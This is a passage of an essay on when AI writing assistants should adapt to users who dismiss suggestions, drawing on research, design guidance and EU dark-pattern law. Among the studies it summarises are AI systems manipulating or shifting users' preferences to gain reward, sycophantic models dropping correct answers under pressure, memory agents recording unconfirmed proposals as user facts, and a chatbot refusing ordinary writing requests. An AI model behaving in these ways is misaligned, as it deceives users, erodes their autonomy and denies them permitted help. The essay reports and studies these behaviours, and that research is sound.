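*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of CIPHER's developers, compares three ways to learn from an edited draft. A model can imitate the final version, which works badly if the user fixed only the worst sentence. It can draw the more cautious conclusion that the final version was better than the original, and nothing more. Or it can learn to reduce the amount of editing. The researchers trained models in these different ways, then let an algorithm favour whichever led to the least editing in use. This combination did better than relying on one kind of signal, but the users were again simulated, and the method still treats an untouched draft as perfect.

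Other systems record more about how users respond. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that stores reusable pieces of users' prompts and records whether people accept, reject, replace or revise each piece. When users often reject a piece in a particular situation, the tool lowers its priority only in comparable situations. This limits the harm from misreading an objection specific to one situation, although someone who ignores every suggestion would still lower the priority of good ones.

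*The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives rules for labelling users' reactions to coding assistants. In one example, a user asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead. The correct label is neutral, because the assistant did what the user asked and the user then wanted something else. Saying "Okay" and moving on to the next task is also neutral. By the same reasoning, a writer who carries on after the assistant rewrites a sentence has neither approved nor rejected the change.

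Assistants that remember past conversations can make this mistake permanent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios in which an AI agent had proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking. The user agreed in some versions and moved on without answering in others. When two existing agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept an unanswered proposal in memory, they recorded it as a fact about the user or as confirmed information in 86–100% of cases, depending on the agent and the underlying model. A writing assistant with the same fault could suggest "property owner", get no response, and store it as the user's preferred term.

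The researchers reduced the problem by adding a separate record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and where it applied, and by adding a check before the agent acted. With one memory system and the model Qwen, the share of matched pairs in which the agent both acted after an acceptance and asked after a silence rose from 21% to 51%.

### Unseen alternatives and shaped reactions

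Users can respond only to what the assistant shows them, however carefully a developer labels their responses. Gmail users, for example, can't accept or dismiss the pronouns it leaves out of its suggestions. An assistant that flags "landlord" but never "property owner" will collect plenty of evidence about the first flag but none about whether users would have welcomed the second. The formula used by Arnold and colleagues has the same limit. It divides by the probability that the old keyboard showed a phrase, so the log provides no evidence about a phrase whose probability was zero. Choosing suggestions at random helps, but only among phrases the keyboard might have shown.

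A writer can also object strongly to suggestions without dismissing any. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues typed fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. A log of dismissals would make it seem that this writer had few complaints.

Earlier suggestions may also partly shape how users react to later ones. Some interviewees came to accept suggestions after only half reading them, while others grew so irritated that they may have stopped considering later ones fairly. Suggestions can also shift users' opinions, possibly even among people who accept none of them. If a user stops dismissing the "landlord" flag after a month, the user may have been persuaded, given up, or started writing "owner" to avoid the underline. A developer who saw only the falling number of dismissals could mistake any of these for an improvement in the suggestions.

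Early responses are less affected by this, but new users are still finding out what the software does. One interviewee disagreed with the view of social media in the assistant's suggestions but accepted a few of them anyway, to see how they worked and how to delete them.

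## When should the assistant adapt to the user?

If an assistant has good evidence that a user objects to the "landlord" flag, it could adapt by changing its later suggestions in response to the user's overrides. The argument for adapting is that the text is the user's speech, the user answers for it, and the norm behind the suggestion is contested, so the developer has no special authority to settle it.

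### Whose speech is it?

A letter that a tenant types and signs is plainly the tenant's speech. That seems less clear as the assistant supplies more of the words. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write an email unaided, a proposal with AI suggesting the next sentence, and a cover letter with an AI coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, people felt 0.85 to 1 point less ownership of the two assisted texts than of the email. Some of that gap may be due to the different kinds of text.

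Half of the participants got suggestions matched to a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points and the share of their text taken from the AI by about five percentage points. Adapting to a writer's style can therefore make a text feel more like the writer's own even though more of it comes from the AI.

That does not refute the premise. A politician's speech is their own because they chose to deliver it, even if someone else drafted it. But it does mean the premise gives the assistant a good reason to respect a word the user chose, and a weaker reason to treat phrasing the user merely accepted as evidence of the user's voice.

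### Who answers for it?

Google's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of design advice for AI products, lists situations in which people prefer to keep control of a task, including when they feel personally responsible for the outcome, when the stakes are high, and when their preferences are hard to put into words. Much of what people write under their own names fits at least one of these. For example, if the term "property owner" leaves a tenant unsure who should fix the boiler, the sender has to deal with the confusion.

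When someone writes on behalf of an employer, the assistant should adapt to the employer. A letting agency, for example, is responsible for the letters its employees send to tenants, so it can reasonably choose their vocabulary. If the agency has chosen "property owner", the assistant should follow that choice even if the employee keeps dismissing it. This doesn't support the developer's own default. If the agency has no policy on the word, the employee is better placed than the developer to guess what the agency would want.

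The employer's authority also has limits. If the same employee uses a work account to write to her own landlord, the agency's house style does not apply to that letter. A house style also cannot make an inaccurate description accurate. For example, someone who rents a flat and sublets a room is the subtenant's landlord but does not own the property.

### Is the norm contested?

The first two premises show that users may keep their words whatever the assistant recommends, but not that the assistant should stop recommending. A user who writes "principle" for "principal" is responsible for the mistake but might still be grateful for repeated reminders. A user who has read the explanation about "landlord" once and disagrees with it learns little from seeing it again.

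How contested a norm is depends on the setting. People may argue about "landlord" in a newspaper, but a legal form may require it. A developer who decides which norms count as contested is also making another value judgement. As a partial check, the developer can see whether writers still disagree about the word after reading the explanation. If many do, the developer should not treat the refusals as mistakes.

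The assistant therefore has the strongest reason to adapt when users write under their own names and have deliberately chosen a word that informed writers disagree about. Even then, the assistant needs to know how widely to apply the choice.

### How far should an override reach?

When a user dismisses a flag on the word "landlord", the override can apply to that instance, that document, that word in every document, or the whole norm behind the flag. Developers have to choose between these because the user hasn't said which they meant.

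| Scope | What happens after the user refuses the flag | If the user meant something wider | If the user meant something narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| This instance | The assistant leaves that "landlord" alone but flags the next one | The user has to dismiss the flag on every page | No narrower choice exists |
| This document | The assistant stops flagging "landlord" in this text | The flag returns in the next letter | A novelist who kept the word for one character gets no advice about the narrator's use of it |
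| This word everywhere | The assistant never flags "landlord" for this user | A user who rejects all such advice still gets a flag on "mankind" | The novelist gets no advice when writing a brochure |
| The whole norm | The assistant stops all inclusive-language suggestions | No wider choice exists within this kind of advice | A user who disliked only "property owner" loses the advice on "policemen" |

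Users can easily see when an assistant has generalised too little from an override, because the flag they dismissed comes back. When it has generalised too far, useful suggestions stop appearing, which is harder to notice. Developers will therefore hear more complaints about repeated flags than about missing suggestions, and may respond by making overrides too broad.

This is a reason to apply an override narrowly at first and let the user widen it. In the earlier worked example, the probability that the user rejected the norm was only 0.38 after a single dismissal, so turning off the whole norm would have been a mistake 62% of the time. If a user repeatedly dismisses a suggestion in a novel, the assistant has good reason to stop making it in that novel, but only weak reason to stop making it in a business letter. Gao and colleagues found the same danger with simulated users, where learning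 one preference for every kind of document sometimes led to more editing than learning nothing.

A scope can also be too narrow. If "landlord" appears 200 times in a manuscript, an assistant that treats each appearance separately will interrupt the author 200 times. After a few silent dismissals, it seems sensible to apply the override to the whole document, and to use a wider scope only if the user explicitly chooses it.

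### Advice on implicit feedback

Published design guidance supports this caution. Microsoft defines explicit feedback as information that users intentionally provide to improve a system, and implicit feedback as information the system gathers from their actions. Closing a flag is deliberate, but it is implicit feedback under these definitions because the user usually does it to get rid of the flag rather than to improve the system. An older version of Apple's design guidelines also classifies marking something as a favourite as implicit feedback, since people do it for their own reasons.

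Google warns designers to be careful about inferring intent, because people may interact with an item out of curiosity or to dismiss it. It also describes a mismatch in scope, in which a person who responds to a video may want more videos about parenthood, but the model learns to show more videos by the same creator. Similarly, a user might reject "property owner" because it leaves out the tenant, while the assistant learns that the user dislikes long phrases.

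One remedy is to state what a choice will do. In one of Google's examples, a running app tells the user that the next recommended run will not include hills, so the user knows when the change will happen and what it covers. Apple suggests labels such as "Mute politics for a week" and options that become progressively more specific. A writing assistant could offer "Stop flagging 'landlord' in this document" and put the wider choices behind a second click. Apple also advises developers to ask for explicit feedback only when necessary, and a menu after every dismissal would annoy users more than the flag does.

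Asking only when the scope is uncertain would reduce interruptions. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. In their example, a viewer has asked for more scientific facts, and the extension cannot tell whether a video about human culture qualifies. It asks the viewer and widens the preference if the answer is yes.

In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those using the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to start the process themselves. Settings that users must remember to revisit may stay wrong for a long time. Videos that users wanted made up 49% of the feeds with the full system and 20% of the other feeds, but the researchers attribute that difference largely to the extension's automatic steering of recommendations. Writing takes more concentration than scrolling,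 so a writing assistant might do better to wait until the writer has finished before asking about preferences.

### Apple's keyboard and swear words

Apple's iPhone keyboard is a well-known example of a released product that adapts to its users. For years, it changed a common swear word to "ducking". In June 2023, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that when people really wanted the word, "the keyboard will learn it, too" (Fortune, 2023). The new system used a language model on the phone. Treisman (2023) reported in *‘What the duck’ no more* that it could learn a person's frequent phrases and habits, which would affect which words it corrected. Apple (2023) said the keyboard would also temporarily underline corrected words and let users restore what they had typed with one tap.

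The case fits all three premises. A message to a friend is the sender's speech, the sender is responsible for it, and people disagree about swearing. The old default was also more forceful than flagging the word, because it replaced the word unless the user stopped it.

Federighi described a feature that learns from each user, although Treisman's headline said that Apple would "stop autocorrecting" the word. Stopping the correction for everybody would replace one default with another. Learning from each user seems better than any single default when users differ this much about a norm, because it can protect people who never swear from an embarrassing slip while letting others type what they mean.

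A keyboard that learns a word from a user's messages to friends could still apply what it learned to a message to a client. The risk is small if the keyboard only stops correcting the word, since the user must still type it. It would be larger if the keyboard began to predict the word. An assistant therefore needs much less evidence to tolerate a user's choice than to reproduce it.

### Flattery, slurs and mistakes

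Critics might worry that an assistant that adapts to people will flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model four sets of instructions, from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user even at the expense of accuracy. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

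The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Another 198 people used one of the versions for feedback on two emails, and the quality of their final emails did not differ detectably between versions. A developer who relied on user approval would have rejected the accuracy-first version, even though it best resisted pressure. However, the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement.

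The assistant can meet this objection by limiting what it adapts. If a user keeps "landlord", the assistant still has no reason to overlook a wrong date or a weak argument in the same letter. This limit is harder to apply when a word is closely tied to a political position. Someone who changes "estate tax" to "death tax" probably opposes the tax, and an assistant might infer this and start adding arguments against it. It should keep the user's term but not treat it as a request for those arguments.

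Adaptation could also entrench a slur, but it helps to distinguish tolerating a word from reproducing it. A historian who quotes a slur has a good reason to keep it, and the assistant can leave it alone throughout that document. That doesn't mean the assistant should suggest the slur elsewhere. The third premise is also weaker for a slur than for "landlord", and the people the slur insults usually don't include the user who overrode the flag.

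A user can accidentally teach the assistant to ignore mistakes they would want to fix. Someone who repeatedly dismisses the correction of "principle" because they are in a hurry may then get no warning when they misuse the word in a job application. Google advises developers to let users change or erase their earlier choices and return to a version without personalisation. Users can then undo a mistaken dismissal, provided they learn of it.

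### Serving a preference the assistant created

An assistant could also adapt to a preference that it helped to create. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", in which a system shifts what users want towards its own objectives over a long period while appearing to serve their wishes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. A standard model of reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score everything an AI does. The paper replaces it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the AI can change the person who will judge its next action.

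In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. If the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, exposing him becomes worthwhile once it can plan at least three steps ahead.

The same could happen with "property owner". Suppose an assistant loses a point for each dismissal and gains a point for each acceptance. A user dismisses the suggestion 10 times, gets used to it, and then accepts it 40 times. Persisting earns 30 points, while dropping the suggestion after the first dismissal would have lost one. An assistant trained to maximise this score would learn to repeat suggestions until such users gave in, and the 40 acceptances would look like evidence that the user had wanted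 "property owner" all along.

Judging everything by the user's initial preferences can cause what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep him that way and try to win him back if he changed his mind. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because he would probably repeat the preference that the AI had maintained.

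The paper compares eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts, and each has a weakness.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's, at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's, at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person's, at the start | The AI can lock in old preferences or leave the person unhappy later |
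| The judgement the person would have reached without the AI | The AI cannot aim to help the person improve on it, and may still cause unwanted influence |
| The person's, at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how their preferences develop | The AI may be able to do very little |
| The person's immediate reaction only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI may be less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the right one |
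| Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only permitted action |

The cautious options may be more practical for a contested word than for AI in general. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing, and a writing assistant can do nothing by not showing the suggestion. A writer who has already refused "property owner" loses very little if the assistant never suggests it again. But somebody learning English may use an assistant to change how they write, and doing nothing would defeat that purpose.

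In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so developers should govern how preferences change. Changes should be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection. They also divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, which is useful for deciding the scope of an override. Closing a flag to finish a letter expresses an immediate want, whereas insisting on "landlord" in a tenants' union leaflet may express a value.

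This leaves much of the original problem unsolved, because someone must still decide which changes a person would accept on reflection. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people about their preferences can change the answers. A partial safeguard for writing assistants would be to keep an explicit override in force until the user withdraws it. The assistant should not treat a fall in dismissals as a withdrawal. Users would need an easy way to see and change their old overrides, or this safeguard would create its own lock-in.

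### When fidelity costs approval

Even without long-term influence, writers may approve of text that represents them less accurately, as the British writers did with paragraphs that made their politics seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this effect in the follow-up experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The AI wrote each paragraph from the writer's bullet points.

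They first added 113 words to the AI's instructions, telling it to preserve the writer's position. The average increase in extremity fell from 7.4 to 6.2 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. A developer therefore cannot assume that an assistant will preserve a writer's position just because it is told to.

Reranking, in which the software picks the least distorting of several AI paragraphs, worked better. The software used the bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem, then compared each AI paragraph's likely extremity with that prediction. Reranking cut the unwanted increase in extremity by 54.6%, but also made writers less likely to prefer the AI's text.

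The likely reason is that readers' impressions of a writer are correlated. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). Reranking therefore also removed part of the AI's boosts that writers had welcomed: about 27% each for how confident and how clear they seemed, and about 17% for how knowledgeable they seemed.

Writers can therefore prefer a text that is less faithful to their views. Reranking lowered writers' preference for the AI's text by about ten percentage points, which gives a commercial developer a reason not to use it, although almost half of the comparisons still favoured the AI's text. The argument from the user's speech supports fidelity as the default, because a writer who approves a fluent paragraph may not have noticed that it overstates their view. But if a writer sees that a version is stronger and still chooses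 it, the assistant should respect that decision. An assistant could offer the faithful version first and a more forceful one on request.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes a few fixed rules from default behaviours, which companies building products on Claude can adjust. Users can also adjust them, within the limits those companies set. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information by default and to use neutral rather than loaded terms. This aim is reasonable, but it does not settle the "landlord" dispute, because each side can regard its own term as neutral.

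OpenAI's Model Spec is more detailed about overrides. In its 2025 editions, some defaults change only when a user explicitly asks. Context or the user's history can implicitly override others, which OpenAI calls guidelines. OpenAI also wants its models to take an objective point of view by default, and to change only the parts of a text that the user has asked them to change. The provision on user history comes closest to covering repeated dismissals, but it does not specify how many dismissals it takes to override a default or how widely the override should apply.

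Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported that month. This ranking helps when a user gives an order and there is a reason for the model to do something else. But a user who dismisses a flag on a word has not given an order, so the ranking does not show whether the assistant should stop flagging that word.

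Neither Anthropic's constitution nor the 2025 editions of the Model Spec set a rule for a user who has dismissed the same suggestion five times. This may be because both documents mainly concern models that receive instructions in words. A word processor may handle the dismissal itself without passing it to the model. In that case, the team that builds the editor decides what a dismissal means, and a published code for the model would not govern that decision.

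## When may the assistant keep suggesting after it has been refused?

Whether the assistant may keep suggesting a change after a refusal depends partly on what is at stake. Suppose a letting agent types "31 June" as the last day of a tenancy and dismisses the flag, then dismisses another flag on "landlord". An assistant that adapted to every override would stop raising both, even though June has only 30 days and the tenant needs to know when to move out.

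### From wrong dates to contested words

An assistant has some reason to repeat a factual correction, because dismissing it does not make the text true. The agent almost certainly wants the right date, and a single dismissal often means only that the user was busy. But the assistant can be wrong or can misread the purpose of the text. A historian quoting a letter with a wrong date must keep the error, and a novelist may give the mistake to an unreliable narrator. Repeating the flag once, just before the agent sends the letter, would catch most oversights. Repeating it again after the agent confirms the date adds nothing.

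A legal or safety risk can justify more persistence. A leaflet that tells patients to take 10 grams of a drug instead of 10 milligrams could kill someone, and preventing a harm that severe justifies many unnecessary warnings. But almost any criticism of a named person carries some risk of a libel claim, and users would soon ignore an assistant that warned them every time. Persistence is therefore easier to defend when the warning identifies a specific and serious harm.

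An employer is responsible for the letters its staff write, so an employee cannot cancel a style rule by clicking "Dismiss", and the assistant may flag the next breach too. However, the employee may have a good reason to break the rule in one letter, and repeating the suggestion to someone who cannot change the rule does little to settle whether it is a good one. It would be more useful to let the employee mark an exception and send any objection to whoever maintains the rule.

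Users have less authority to refuse a suggestion when the text could harm somebody else. For example, a building manager might mention one tenant's illness in a message to all the residents. If the manager dismisses a warning about this, the tenant still hasn't consented and has no way to respond to the warning. Possible harm to others seems the best reason to keep suggesting after a user has understood the suggestion and refused it. But the assistant seldom knows enough to tell whether the warning is justified. The tenant may have asked the manager to explain, and a reporter may need to publish details that a powerful person wants hidden.

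"Harm" can also be defined so broadly that it includes any offence a reader might take, and every contested word would then count as harming third parties. One check is whether people who disagree about the wording would still agree that the result is harmful. For example, most people would object to a manager revealing a tenant's illness without permission, whatever they think of the word "landlord".

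Defenders of a contested norm can still make a serious case for repeating a suggestion. If each use of "policemen" slightly discourages women from joining the police, the total harm across millions of documents could be large. People also use familiar words out of habit, and a reminder might make them think. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied a much stronger intervention. It asked 22 creative writers to react to a chatbot that refused ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story, and explained why or suggested other activities. Whether a refusal could prompt reflection depended on the stage of writing, the writer's beliefs about good writing, and the role the writer wanted AI to play. The paper also notes the risk of reactance, a backlash against a perceived loss of control.

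Every side of a dispute can use the argument for repetition. A developer who opposes the estate tax could keep suggesting "death tax" because each use of "estate tax" supposedly makes an unjust tax sound harmless. A user who has read the explanation has already stopped to think. And if rejected suggestions can shift opinions, which the autocomplete experiments make plausible but do not establish, repeating them would pressure the user without offering a new reason. For a contested norm, the assistant should therefore stop making the suggestion after one explicit override or a few silent dismissals.

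### The expected-value rule

"A few" is vague, and a developer has to choose a number. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) offers a way to calculate one. It describes LookOut, a program that read emails in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule any meeting they mentioned. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help and acted only if acting had a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing.

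For a writing assistant, let *p* be the chance that the user accepts a suggestion. Let *g* be the benefit if the user takes it and *c* the cost if the user dismisses it, both compared with not showing it. The expected value of showing the suggestion is then

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is zero when *p* equals *c*/(*g* + *c*). The assistant should show the suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above that threshold and stop when it falls below. Only the ratio of *g* to *c* matters, so the units are arbitrary.

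As an invented example, suppose the developer expects users to accept the "landlord" suggestion a quarter of the time. The developer treats this estimate as a record of one acceptance in four showings, and adds each new dismissal to it. After *n* dismissals in a row, the expected acceptance rate is 1/(4 + *n*). The table shows the value of showing the suggestion again when *c* is 1.

| Dismissals so far | Chance of acceptance | Value if *g* = 5 | Value if *g* = 50 |
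|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 11.75 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 9.20 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1/7 | −0.14 | 6.29 |
| 47 | 1/51 | −0.88 | 0 |
| 48 | 1/52 | −0.88 | −0.02 |

With *g* at 5, the threshold is 1/6. After the second dismissal, the chance of acceptance equals the threshold, so showing the suggestion and not showing it are equally good. If the assistant keeps suggesting when the two options are tied, it stops after the third dismissal.

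Now suppose the developer favours the cause behind "property owner" and sets *g* at 50. The threshold falls to 1/51, and the assistant stops only after the 48th dismissal. The user behaves the same way in both cases. With these starting numbers, each extra point of *g* adds one more repetition, so whose values set *g* matters most, and the rule does not specify this.

In Horvitz's version, the values are meant to be the user's. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly. A developer who raises *g* because society would benefit changes what the rule measures. That may be right for the fatal dose, where the patient's life should count, but for a contested word it makes the developer's opinion look like the result of a calculation.

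The rule also gives users no right to refuse. Suppose a user clicks "do not suggest this again" and the chance of acceptance drops to 1 in 100. The assistant would stop making the suggestion if *g* is 50 but continue if *g* is 500, because under the rule the click is only evidence about what the user will accept. To make explicit overrides binding, developers have to add a separate limit, with an exception for serious harm.

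### Quieter ways to persist

After a refusal, an assistant can persist without showing the same underline again. Besides acting or doing nothing, Horvitz considered having the software ask the user first. A question is usually less disruptive than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so it suits cases where the probability that the user wants the action is intermediate. LookOut could also put a red check mark on its icon to show that it would have acted, and leave the user to decide whether to look.

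A writing assistant could similarly replace an underline with a faint mark in the margin. Suppose the mark gains 2 if the user takes the suggestion and loses 0.2 otherwise, while the underline still gains 5 or loses 1. The best policy is then to underline "landlord" the first time, switch to the faint mark after one dismissal, and stop after the eighth, counting each ignored mark as a dismissal.

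Horvitz also notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. His team found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user did not respond, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz compared this to the behaviour of an "intuitive, courteous butler". Similarly, an assistant that notices a wrong date would wait until the writer has finished the letter before pointing it out.

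### What does repetition cost?

So far we have assumed that each dismissal places the same burden on the user, however many there are. Evidence from medicine suggests that this is too optimistic. Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But people who see too many warnings can stop paying attention to the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

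Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for this effect among primary care clinicians in the United States. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It fell by a further 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The second figure is more relevant here because it concerns repetition and not just volume. The researchers did not assign reminders at random, so differences between patients may explain some of the decline.

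In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on constant advice. Their analysis covered 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could change each answer after hearing from an AI. The AI advised a randomly chosen group every time and withheld advice from the others on two of the middle four decisions. All the advice was sound, but participants never learned whether their answers were right.

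On the last two decisions, people who rated themselves highly on financial skill accepted 38% of the recommendations after constant advice and 53% when the AI had sometimes held back. Everyone else accepted 73% and 68% respectively, though that difference was not statistically significant. Constant advice therefore seems most likely to put off confident users, and a writer who has deliberately chosen "landlord" is probably more like them than like the rest.

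The loss of attention could lead people to miss useful corrections. Self-rated experts who got constant advice accepted corrections to their wrong first answers 57% of the time at the start and 41% later. This decline is based on few responses and fell just short of statistical significance. Acceptance did not fall among the self-rated experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice.

Repeated disagreement did not seem to be the cause, since experts whom the AI had contradicted more often were no less likely to accept its later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of weighing each recommendation, but they estimate that reduced effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point gap. The comparison is also complicated because, in cases where one group got no advice, the other was advised to switch to another option, even if the participant's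 first choice was equally good. And since every recommendation concerned a new decision, the experiment does not show how people react when advice they have refused is repeated, which may well annoy them more.

If unwanted suggestions make users ignore useful ones, the expected-value rule should count that loss. Suppose each dismissal of the "landlord" flag makes the user 2 percentage points less likely to heed a later warning worth 50 points, such as one about a wrong date. That raises *c* from 1 to 2. With *g* at 5, the threshold rises to 2/7, above the starting acceptance rate of 1/4, so the assistant should not show the flag even once.

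Growing irritation also limits how far a developer can push a favoured cause. If *c* starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each dismissal, the assistant with *g* at 5 stops after the first dismissal. The one with *g* at 50 stops after the sixth instead of the 48th, so the developer's values still affect when the assistant stops, but much less.

### Does the case for nudging survive a refusal?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge, a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding any option. In *Nudge* (2008), they answer the complaint that nudging is paternalistic by arguing that some default is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. They also say that a nudge must take little effort or money to avoid, so anyone who dislikes it can choose something else, and that it should be intended to make people better off by their own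 judgment.

This defence works fairly well for the first "landlord" flag. The assistant needs some default when it knows nothing about the user, and flagging no words is also a default. Dismissing one flag also takes only a moment.

The argument for a default is much weaker after the user has refused. A default is unavoidable only while the user's choice is unknown, and after a refusal the assistant can leave the word alone. Opting out is also no longer easy if the user has to keep doing it. If each dismissal takes three seconds, a novelist who uses "landlord" 200 times loses ten minutes, and the interruptions probably do more harm than the lost time. The user has also made a judgement about what makes the text better, and although it may have been hasty, the developer needs a reason to think so.

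Restoring a default after someone has refused it is sometimes justified, however. British employers must enrol eligible staff in a workplace pension, and staff can opt out. About every three years, employers must re-enrol most of those who have left. Someone who could not spare the money at 25 may be able to at 28 but never get round to rejoining. Re-enrolment is easier to justify because the interval is long, the stakes are high, and most people want some income in retirement.

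A flag on "landlord" that returns in the next paragraph has none of these features. An assistant would be closer to the pension example if it showed users their disabled suggestions once a year and asked whether to keep them off. Their circumstances may have changed by then, and answering one question about the whole list would take little time.

### Nagging and Article 25

Designers call it "nagging" when software repeatedly interrupts users to ask for something they have already declined. Nagging is a type of dark pattern, which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes as a design trick that pushes people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Colin Gray and colleagues included nagging in their 2018 classification of dark patterns and gave the example of Instagram asking users to turn on notifications. Users could choose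 "Not Now" or "OK", but not "never".

A writing assistant that offers "Dismiss" but no lasting refusal has the same fault. An underline is less intrusive than a pop-up, though, because the user can keep typing, and it appears in response to something the user has written. The clearest case of nagging would be a pop-up that kept asking a user to turn inclusive-language suggestions back on.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on particular practices, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made, but it does not ban every repeated request.

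Most word processors fall outside Article 25. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. A word processor that keeps private letters on a company's servers does not normally disseminate them to the public, and an option to publish a document is usually a minor feature. Article 25 could apply to an assistant built into a social network such as LinkedIn if it kept offering to improve a post after the user had refused, because the assistant would be part of the platform's interface.

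*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article also exempts practices already covered by EU rules on unfair commercial practices and data protection. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued in May that the Act's scope and enforcement were not enough to prevent harmful design.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would fill part of this gap. It would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, its Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. That could include a company that supplies a word processor to consumers. The rules would probably not protect the letting agent at work, because they cover only commercial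 practices aimed at consumers.

A flag on "landlord" would still fit the proposal awkwardly, since it would mainly protect people's economic choices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. This would help a regulator challenge prompts that manipulate people into keeping a writing assistant. It would help less with a suggestion that changes only their wording, and an annoying flag is more likely to drive customers away than to keep them.

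The proposal also blacklists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), published days before the proposal, reported that a draft listed ten. The Commission could add others without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in the cross-border cases it handled itself.

None of this is in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force. There is some public demand for them. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation wanted binding rules on dark patterns, and that many complained of "click fatigue"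 from constant prompts. People who answer such consultations probably care more about the subject than the general public does.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. For a writing assistant, much would depend on what counts as a choice the user has already made. A developer could argue that each new use of "landlord" presents a new choice, so flagging it again is not a repeated request. That argument is reasonable if the user dismissed the earlier flag without comment, but hard to accept if the user clicked "do not suggest this again" and the flag came back after a software update.

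## Does telling users about the assistant's norms help?

A developer who keeps a contested default can at least tell users what norms or leanings lie behind the assistant's suggestions. This disclosure has two aims. One is to reduce the default's influence, on the theory that writers who know an assistant is slanted will discount what it suggests. The other is to let people decide for themselves whether to consent, switch to another tool or complain. A notice can help people make that decision even if it doesn't reduce the influence.

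### Warnings about slanted autocomplete

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues tested the first aim in their four-topic experiment. Dolan reports that they warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and debriefed others immediately after it. They expected the warnings to work because participants in their first experiment had mostly failed to notice the bias, and because similar messages have helped people resist misinformation. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion.

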